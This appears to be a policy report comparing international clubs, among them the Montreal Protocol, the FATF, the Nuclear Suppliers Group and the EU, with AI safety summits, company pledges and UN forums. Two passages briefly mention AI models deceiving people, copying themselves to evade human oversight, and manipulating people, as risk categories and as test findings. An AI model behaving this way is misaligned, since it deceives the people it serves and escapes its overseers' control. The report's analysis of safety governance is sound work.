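The richest countries probably acted mostly because substitutes were cheap. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would have gained about $1.3 trillion even if it had acted alone, so it did not face the dilemma in Barrett's model. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts were largely voluntary, because many countries had reduced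 their emissions before the Protocol required it.

The fund seems to have mattered most for China and India. Both had large home markets and could make their own CFCs, so a trade ban was not much of a threat. Both stayed out at first. In 1990 the richer parties created the fund with $160 million for its first three years, and promised $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

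Taiwan is better evidence that the trade restrictions worked. It could not join the Protocol, because the UN does not recognise it as a state, and it could not get money from the fund. It cut its use of CFCs anyway, and as a large exporter it had good reason to fear the restrictions. But it could also buy the new substitutes, so even this case does not isolate the effect of the threat. A successful threat is also hard to study because nobody has to carry it out.

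Some later trade agreements added another incentive by requiring their members to comply with the Protocol. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman use trade agreements signed since 1987 to study how such clauses relate to the time countries took to ratify. These clauses can account for only part of the growth in membership, since most countries had ratified by 1997 and many of the trade agreements came later.

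Conduct changed along with the law, and countries have ended about 99% of their production and use of the chemicals that the Protocol controls. There have been lapses. Lundberg and colleagues cite a recent rise in emissions from China of CFC-11, a banned gas. Scientists noticed the rise at air-monitoring stations in neighbouring countries, and emissions later fell.

The closest equivalent for AI would be for A and B to ban imports of AI services from D. This would hurt a data centre in D with paying customers in A and B, but it would have little effect on the company from B that secretly trained its model there, because the company could use the model internally or take the weights home.

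### The Financial Action Task Force and its lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), created in 1989 by the G7, a group of large rich democracies, writes the main international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its 40 recommendations have no legal force of their own. According to FATF (2022), it had only 39 members, two of them regional organisations, but 206 jurisdictions had committed to the recommendations, including some that are not states, such as the Cayman Islands. Most did so through one of nine regional bodies. Zerden (2022) notes in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* that these bodies extended the rules to non-members without fundamentally changing who governs the FATF.

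Experts from other governments and international organisations periodically evaluate each country and grade both its laws and how well they work. A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve, and if it does too little, the FATF names it publicly. Members were slow to accept public naming. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) recounts that in the early years they could not agree even on a list of countries with good systems. In 2000 they listed 16 jurisdictions within four months, and they added eight more the following year. By 2006 they had removed all of them. They then suspended the process, largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund criticised it.

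The FATF's current system dates from 2010. The grey list names countries that have promised to fix their problems, and the blacklist names those that have made too little progress. Only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar were on the blacklist after the FATF's October 2026 meeting, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). The grey list had 22 names in February, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). The FATF added two countries and removed two in June, as the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) reports, and removed four in October, leaving 18.

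Grey-listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) carries no formal penalty. The political scientist Julia Morse argues that it works through banks. Regulators fine banks that fail to screen their customers, so banks use the FATF's lists as a simple measure of which countries are risky. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive. The country's own banks then ask their government to pass whatever laws will get it off the list. Morse calls this unofficial market enforcement.

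*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) tested two parts of this argument. It compared how soon listed and unlisted countries criminalized terrorist financing, using survival analysis, which estimates how likely an event is at each point in time if it has not happened yet. In a later talk about her book, Morse said that listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt a strong law. After 60 months, almost all listed countries had one, while an unlisted country had only about a 25% chance of having one. The paper also used quarterly banking data from 2010 to 2015 and found that listing was associated with a fall of about 14% in cross-border bank liabilities, which are mainly deposits and debt.

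Listing by the FATF has a large effect on countries' laws, but some of the difference between listed and unlisted countries comes from how the FATF chooses countries and what it tells them to do. It lists countries because their laws are weak, and they have to strengthen those laws to get off the list. In 2009 none of the countries that it later listed had a strong law, compared with about 20% of those it never listed. The listed countries therefore started behind, but they ended up well ahead. Some outsiders on the list adopted a comprehensive law much earlier than Germany, a member that the FATF did not list.

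The effect on money is much less certain. Case-Ruchala and Nance repeated Morse's analysis and noticed that missing data had reduced her sample from 3,288 observations to 656, and from 47 listed countries to ten. When they included all 47, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. They had to drop the control variables to keep the larger sample, but doing the same in the smaller sample had barely changed Morse's result, so the different set of countries seems to explain why the effect disappeared. They also found no effect on international investment in shares and bonds.

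Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) did find an effect in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a newer working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank. They combined several sets of financial data and looked for sudden changes on the dates when the FATF published its decisions. They found that grey-listing reduced inflows of money by 1.3% to 2.6% of a country's quarterly GDP. The fall was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. Only 40% to 70% of it reversed after delisting, probably because banks that have ended a relationship are slow to rebuild it.

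These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things over different periods. A modest fall in new payments may not show up in the total amount banks owe. Fear of losing access to foreign banks may also be enough to make governments act, even if they don't know the true effect. Listing seems likely to do some financial harm to some countries, and very likely to make governments pass laws.

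It is much less clear that it stops criminals. In its 2022 report the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But it gave 97% of the 120 assessed countries low or moderate effectiveness ratings for getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. Only 10% supervised those businesses effectively. Just over half had adequate laws on who really owns a company, and only 9% applied them effectively. In the least developed countries, 84% of the assessed outcomes had low ratings, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

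Like the listed countries, the rich members that wrote the rules pass laws they don't fully apply. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96% of states largely comply with the recommendation to make money laundering a crime, yet field experiments show that banks often fail to screen their customers properly, and wealthy countries are among the worst.

Some evidence points the other way. Morse says that terrorist attacks become fewer and less deadly after a country adopts a comprehensive law on terrorist financing. She adds that the law may not be the cause, since a worried government probably takes other steps at the same time. Davis (2024), in *Measuring the Impact of CTF Legislation*, points out that one major database of attacks includes domestic terrorism while another covers only cross-border attacks, so tests using them should give different results. Nobody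 has good figures on how much money laundering takes place.

The system also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Some banks leave small, risky markets rather than pay for extra checks, and Morse describes Caribbean countries where only one of four or five international banks remains. The FATF has urged banks not to cut off whole countries, but it cannot order them to stay.

If A and B published a list of countries that host large training runs without safety tests, they would need private companies to have a reason to avoid those countries. Insurers and large cloud customers might have one if their home regulators held them responsible. Developers who want to avoid the tests might use the list to choose a host. Case-Ruchala and Nance mention earlier research which found that bank assets and liabilities in tax havens sometimes rose after the havens were listed.

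### Nuclear suppliers and India's exemption

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sets different duties for the five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 and for its other parties. The five may keep their weapons for now but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 190 states have accepted this unequal bargain. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and India has always called the treaty discriminatory.

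In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they may sell and to whom. The group now has 48 members, who decide by consensus, and its guidelines are not legally binding. Since 1992 its members have agreed to sell reactors and fuel to states other than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states only if the buyers accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear activities.

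Staying outside left India short of nuclear fuel. It has little uranium of its own, and by 2008 its power reactors were running at about half their capacity. But it had learned to build reactors itself, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. Pakistan, which tested its own a few weeks later, had built its programme with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands and with help from China, which did not join the suppliers' group until 2004. The controls made both programmes slower and more expensive, but they came too late and had too many gaps to stop either.

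In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule on full inspections. India promised to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA inspection and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. It did not have to join the NPT, limit its production of material for weapons or open the other eight reactors to inspection.

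Supporters of the exemption argued that some inspections were better than almost none and that India was never going to give up its weapons. Critics replied that the exemption rewarded India for refusing a treaty that nearly every other country had accepted. They also feared that imported uranium would free India's own supply for bombs.

India has kept its promises. It has not tested a weapon since 1998, and it buys uranium from several countries for the reactors under inspection. But its arsenal has grown from 60–70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in 2025, according to estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The exemption probably isn't the main reason, because Pakistan's arsenal grew from about 60 to about 170 over the same period without an exemption. India was also building weapons before 2008 and had a rival on each side.

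The exemption did some wider damage, though less than many critics feared. No state left the NPT over it. Pakistan demanded the same treatment and did not get it. From 2009 Pakistan blocked talks in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, and gave the exemption as one of its reasons. China went on to build more reactors in Pakistan, saying that they were covered by a contract from before it joined the group, though several other members doubted this. In 2016 China opposed India's application for full membership on the grounds that members should belong to the NPT.

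In return for the exemption, India made only changes that did not weaken its arsenal. The exemption also left the suppliers with much less influence, since India no longer needed to give up anything more to get fuel. A government that controls the supply of AI chips would face the same choice with an important outsider. If A sold chips to D in return for inspections of only some data centres, A would learn more about D than before, but D could put its most sensitive customers in the uninspected ones.

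### The European Union's market

The law professor Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the European Union's ability to set rules that companies follow around the world. The EU can do this without other governments' agreement by making compliance a condition of selling to its roughly 450 million people. Companies may then find it easier to follow the same rules everywhere. Foreign governments sometimes then adopt similar laws, often because their own exporters already comply and want their local competitors to do the same.

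Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. AI services meet some of them much better than others.

| Condition | What it means | Do AI services meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Leaving the market costs more than complying | Mostly, though some developers have withheld products |
| Regulatory capacity | Officials can write the rules and enforce them | Partly, because the EU has legal powers but few specialists compared with the developers |
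| Strict rules | The rules demand more than those elsewhere | Largely, for general-purpose models |
| Inelastic targets | The regulated activity cannot move away to escape the rules | Yes for sales to Europeans, no for models that a company only uses itself elsewhere |
| Indivisibility | One standard for the whole world costs less than several | Yes for training and testing, often no for features |

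The best-known evidence comes from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. Microsoft announced that it would extend the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish company to contracts with its American one, putting them outside the regulation's reach. Both companies faced the same rule and market, so the Brussels effect depends partly on how much a company earns from the practice the EU restricts.

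Broader data suggest that some conduct did change outside Europe. Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the regulation took effect to six months after. Websites, including ones that the regulation did not legally bind, reduced their connections to outside technology companies, which often collect data on visitors. The study covers only the short run, and some sites that were not bound may have changed because their suppliers did.

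Many governments have also passed privacy laws. Graham Greenleaf counted 120 countries with such laws in 2017 and 162 in 2023. The EU encourages these laws by letting personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate. But 120 countries already had privacy laws before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, and a government can meet the EU's requirements without changing much at home. To qualify in 2019, Japan adopted extra safeguards that apply only to data from Europe.

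The EU's AI Act also reaches beyond Europe, because it covers any company that puts an AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based or trained the model. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document how the models work and publish a summary of the training data. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was trained with slightly more than that, so the Act could bind a Chinese developer that never agreed to it, if the developer wanted European customers.

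In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that explains how developers can meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories. Refusing the code does not exempt a company from the Act.

Developers usually sell the same model in the EU and elsewhere, because training a separate one for Europe would be extremely expensive. Tests done for the EU therefore effectively cover users everywhere. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also have no separate European version. But the EU did not necessarily cause the testing. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and the drafters of the EU's code of practice borrowed from what the leading companies were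 already doing.

Companies often offer different features and access in Europe. In 2024 and 2025 Meta released models that could interpret images, but their licences excluded people and companies based in the EU. After Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked the service there for about a month. It brought ChatGPT back with an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data. At about the same time it gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training, although it may have planned to do so anyway.

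This evidence comes mostly from announcements and licences, and it is too thin to show how much the EU has changed what developers do abroad, but it fits Bradford's fifth condition quite well. A rule about how a company tests a model is likely to affect the model everywhere it is released, while a rule about what users can see or switch off may change only the version offered in the EU. Neither kind of rule has much effect on a model that a company trains outside the EU and keeps for its own use there.

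### Other suppliers and real changes in conduct

These clubs differ in what they withheld and in how easily outsiders could do without it.

| Club | What it withheld | From whom | Could outsiders go elsewhere? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in CFCs and products containing them, and money from the fund | Non-parties, though compliant ones could keep trading | Rarely, except for countries that made their own | Both laws and conduct |
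| FATF | A good reputation with foreign banks | Listed countries, including a few members | Rarely, for payments in major currencies | Mostly laws |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Reactors, fuel and equipment | States without full inspections, except India after 2008 | Sometimes, through smuggling, non-members or their own industry | The pace and cost of weapons programmes, and some inspections |
| European Union | Permission to sell to Europeans | Companies that do not comply | Yes, if they could afford to lose European customers | Some conduct, mainly where one global version was cheaper |

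Control of supply helps, but it doesn't by itself explain why some clubs changed outsiders' conduct more than others. Few countries can do without foreign banks, so the FATF's threat is serious, yet most of the countries it assesses do poorly at preventing financial crime. The ozone restrictions threatened much less, but conduct changed far more under them. Companies had cheap substitutes, so they gave up little by complying, and scientists could measure the banned gases in the air. By contrast, a bank saves money by ignoring its own screening rules, and outsiders rarely find out unless someone leaks its files.

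If this pattern holds for AI, promise (b) looks more like the banking case than the ozone case. A and B might well persuade D to pass a law requiring safety tests, especially if D needs their chips or customers. But running the tests would slow D's data centres and lose them business, and nobody abroad could tell whether they had run the tests.

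## Have AI commitments open to all states been taken up?

The clubs that put pressure on outsiders all had something to withhold, but most AI commitments that governments have offered to many states since 2023 include no such benefit. A government loses very little by refusing to sign, since signing only gets its name on a list. The number of signatures therefore matters less than what governments agreed to, which critical states stayed away and whether anyone then acted differently.

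### The summit declarations

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU endorsed a declaration there, and New Zealand joined them a year later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. It gives developers a particularly strong responsibility for testing such models. The countries and the EU promised little more than joint research and safety policies that could differ from country to country.

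Six months later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They said a model could pose a severe risk if it gave terrorists meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China, Brazil and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not this statement.

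The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), issued in Paris in February, contains no such proposals. The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and praised the two earlier summits, but the only risk they named was to the integrity of information. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry, while a British spokesperson said the statement was vague about global governance and did not go far enough on national security.

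The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi in February, has the most signatures but the least content on safety. An early list names 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91. The United States and Britain returned as signatories. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the text, as did Iran and Israel. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety", "risk" or "frontier".

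| Summit | Countries | Leading AI countries missing | What they agreed about the gravest risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | None | Catastrophic harm is possible, and understanding it is urgent |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 | China | Help with weapons and evasion of oversight are severe risks, and governments will look for thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | 57 on the first list | The United States and Britain | Nothing specific |
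| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 on an early list | None | Nothing specific |

Governments seem to have kept one sentence from Bletchley at New Delhi, but in a much weaker form. At Bletchley in 2023, they said that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". At New Delhi in 2026, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later version replaces "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important", and it no longer mentions ways to address them.

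The safety content thinned as signatures grew, though not steadily, and the strongest text has the fewest signatures. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, 26 (all but Nigeria and Türkiye) are on the early New Delhi list, and all 26 had accepted much stronger language before. Britain had refused to sign in Paris partly because the text was too weak on security, then signed a weaker one a year later. The need to suit less willing new members may therefore not explain the dilution.

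The hosts' priorities and the change of government in Washington in January 2025 probably matter at least as much as the number of members. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes India as widening the agenda from frontier risks to economic development. It groups Paris with the earlier summits that focused on safety, which overstates the Paris text's focus on safety. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, already has the final wording of the paragraph on security, so negotiators did not cut the safety language at the last minute in New Delhi.

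There is little evidence that any of the four declarations changed governments' conduct. Governments did support an international scientific report on AI safety, as they had resolved to do at Bletchley, and it has continued to appear. The thresholds are the clearest failure, because ministers had set themselves a task and a deadline, and the governments that met in Paris moved on to other subjects.

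### A company pledge and its Chinese counterpart

Companies had the same deadline and did rather better. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how it would stay below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not. Each also promised to publish its safety framework on these points before the Paris summit. Governments took on no duties under these commitments, which the leaders at Seoul merely "note" in their own declaration, published by the UK government.

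By March 2025 METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all among the twenty signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before they signed, so the pledge could have prompted at most nine. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit. That timing is better evidence of an effect than any available for the governments' declarations, but it doesn't show that the companies built safer models.

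None of the twelve companies was Chinese, though the Beijing company Zhipu had signed at Seoul. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models by attacking them, protect data and computing infrastructure, be open about their models and research frontier risks. They did not promise to set thresholds or to stop if a model crossed one.

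Chinese researchers filled part of this gap. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, published a framework with "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and deception. It reported that no model had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people.

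China also gained a rough equivalent of the government safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others set up to test models. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in public in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit. It is a network of existing universities and laboratories, including Tsinghua University. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concluded in 2025 that its main job was to represent China in international discussions, whereas the British institute has a large staff of its own to test models.

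There are three plausible explanations for the similarity between these Chinese measures and the foreign ones.

- **Imitation.** The Chinese pledge came seven months after Seoul and took the same unusual form, a list of voluntary promises that rival companies sign together. Through Zhipu, the Chinese industry knew the Seoul text. The red lines for "intolerable" outcomes echo its vocabulary, and CnAISDA made its debut at a foreign summit, in front of the institutes it resembles.
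- **Parallel invention.** Since 2023 Chinese law has required developers to assess the security of many public chatbots before release. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Some of the companies' promises may just restate what their own government already wanted.
- **Common pressure.** Developers in both countries were building similar models, with similar faults, and all of them wanted customers and officials to trust them.

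Imitation seems to best explain the form of these measures, and domestic pressure seems to explain much of their content. This is close to what Acharya calls localisation. Chinese organisers borrowed the ideas of a joint pledge and a national institute, left out the promise to stop, and put more emphasis on data and infrastructure, which Chinese authorities already regulated. Coercion is unlikely, since no foreign government made anything conditional on the pledge.

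The lack of a stopping rule matters more than the similarity between the commitments. If state A's companies promise not to train past an intolerable risk and state B's companies promise only to test, A's companies may have to stop training while B's continue.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

The norm that people, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons has spread across the same political divide, and this time the borrowed wording is easy to trace. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the other parties to the NPT that they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. They described this as long-standing policy, so they gave up nothing. "Informing" matters because it covers the early-warning systems a president relies on to know whether missiles are on the way.

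The United States then tried to get other states to accept the sentence. It put a version into the first draft of a declaration on military AI in February 2023 but dropped it from the text it opened for endorsement that November. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states accepted it as part of a longer document on military AI. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the document.

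Two months later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China was the first nuclear-armed state outside the Western alliance to join the three in saying so. But their statement is narrower than the 2022 one because it covers only the decision itself. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system wrongly reported an attack would not violate it.

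In 2025 Mexico took the norm to the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote. According to OKDiario's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026), Mexico's foreign ministry feared that AI could introduce programming mistakes, cyber failures and autonomous behaviour into the management of nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. The three governments that had introduced the norm, Britain, France and the United States, voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

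They probably objected to this text rather than to the norm. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", which include far more equipment than the critical actions the three had in mind. The demand also applied "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and states that rely on these weapons tend to resist such language. Neither Britain nor France opposed a broader resolution on military AI that passed in the same session by 167 votes to five, so they did not object to the UN discussing the subject in general.

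The United States opposed that broader resolution and one on autonomous weapons. A year earlier, only North Korea and Russia had voted in committee against a similar text on military AI, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The change of administration in Washington explains the US shift better than anything in the resolutions. Russia has been more consistent. Its ambassador to the UN sees no reason for further limits on military AI, as 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports.

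The vote of 118 to nine overstates support for the norm among nuclear-armed states, because most of the states in favour have no nuclear weapons. It also overstates the opposition, because three of the nine opponents had already accepted the central point. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against the resolution, but they may not accept its full scope.

Progress since then has come mostly from states without nuclear weapons. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes that the NPT's review conference ended in May 2026 without a consensus, so its parties adopted no common text there. In December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to ensure human control. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the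 meeting.

The norm has probably not changed anyone's conduct so far. No government is known to have planned to let a machine decide on its own, and leaders have their own reasons for keeping that power. Outsiders also cannot check, because the software is among the most secret that any state has. The norm might still be useful later if a government wanted to automate more of its response because missiles had become faster, and officials could point to their own president's promise.

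### Declarations on military AI

States have also endorsed four broader declarations on military AI. Three came from a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The fourth is the American declaration from which the sentence on nuclear weapons was removed.

| Declaration | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
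| American political declaration, November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit | No | No |

In The Hague, governments agreed on little more than the need to use military AI responsibly. Under the American text, states should test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that goes wrong. In A Coruña, in Spain, governments considered 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Only 35 of the 85 states present signed them at the summit.

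Support fell here as the texts became more detailed, whereas at the civilian summits it rose as the texts became less detailed. Both patterns fit the view that agreements with many signatories tend to require little of them. But the number of signatories in 2026 also reflects strained relations between Washington and its allies, and governments that did not sign on the day could do so later. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

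Negotiators have not turned these principles into law. In 2025 the General Assembly voted 164 to six for a resolution encouraging work on an instrument covering autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained. In November 2026 the talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to hold more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and says it is still undecided whether future rules will be legally binding. The talks proceed by consensus, so the states that backed the resolution could not overrule the United States and Russia.

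### The Council of Europe's convention

The only treaty in this group comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024, and states outside Europe may join. Signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Switzerland and Ukraine. China took no part in drafting the convention.

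The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe, and it did not have them at the end of 2025. The United States signed under President Biden, but the current administration's dislike of international AI rules makes American ratification unlikely.

The convention would in any case do little about frontier AI. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights throughout their life cycle, and must assess and reduce the risks. But the convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also largely exempts research and development until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. Each party may either apply the convention's duties to private companies directly or take other suitable measures.

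So even if D ratified the convention, A might have no grounds under it to complain about the secret training run, because nobody had released the model. The drafters probably needed these exemptions to get signatures from states with large armies and intelligence services. They made the treaty easier to join by leaving out much of what worries A and B.

### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN is the one forum where every state takes part. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed, without a vote, to create an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI. But in February 2026, when 117 states voted to appoint the scientists, the United States and Paraguay voted against.

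The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments had given it no power to adopt rules, so it could not impose duties on anyone. Under its mandate, the formal result is a summary by the two governments that chair it, which can feed into a review of UN digital policy in 2027. The meeting could also give small states a hearing and draw attention to the scientists' findings. Both bodies cover only civilian uses of AI.

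In November 2026 the Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft supporting the panel and the dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions. Russian reports, including Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*, give 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft, and Brazil, China and India voted for it. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

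Few of the opponents were rejecting AI safety. The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that it tried to influence the 2027 review before the real discussions had started, and Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, however, told Russian media that Western states could not accept sharing technology or preventing a few countries and companies from monopolising AI, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Both accounts are probably partly true. The sponsors were also a problem, since many European governments would hesitate to support any draft from Russia while its war in Ukraine continued.

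Some poorer countries worried about the practical matter of funding. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the second dialogue. A forum open to all states is less universal in practice if many cannot afford to send experts.

The United States and China, the two leading states in AI, disagree about whether the UN should have any role. At the Security Council in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China called for limits and close cooperation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, suggested that some major powers wanted to preserve their technological lead through monopoly. China gives up less by taking this position, because American developers are ahead. That month the two governments also agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents, and China has been recruiting members for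 a new World AI Cooperation Organization.

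## What do the small AI groupings require, and whom do they leave out?

While governments agreed on little in forums open to every state, some also formed smaller groups. A small group can require more of its members and withhold its benefits from other states, which is how the trade and finance clubs influenced outsiders. The table shows five AI groups and agreements as they stood in late November 2026.

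| Grouping | Members | What members undertake | What they receive | How others join | Any safety duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | The United States and China | To warn each other of AI incidents and keep talking | Warnings from the other side | No known way | Yes, but only to give warnings |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan by June 2026 | Nothing binding; they support cooperation on supply chains | The prospect of technology and investment from partners | By signing the declaration, in practice with Washington's agreement | No |
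| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | The United States and nine partners | To cooperate against theft and smuggling of AI technology | Help in protecting their supply chains | No stated procedure; all ten already took part in Pax Silica | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 founding countries, including China and Russia | To support the organisation's aims | A seat in a new body in Shanghai | No terms in the signing announcement | Safety is an aim, with no specific duty announced |
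| International network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at the start | Nothing binding; they run joint tests and share methods | Other members' methods and some of their results | Existing members decide | Safety testing is its main work, but nobody has to test |

Pax Silica's members control things that outsiders want, especially advanced chips, but they don't ask for safety measures in return. The incident channel and the institutes' network deal with safety, but they provide little that their members could withhold from outsiders.

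### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US–China channel is the closest real counterpart to promise (a), under which A and B report serious incidents to each other. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The dialogue was to cover the technology's benefits as well as its risks (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

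The two governments describe some of this in different words. According to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two presidents also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Chinese reports of Xi Jinping's remarks in November still used "artificial intelligence".

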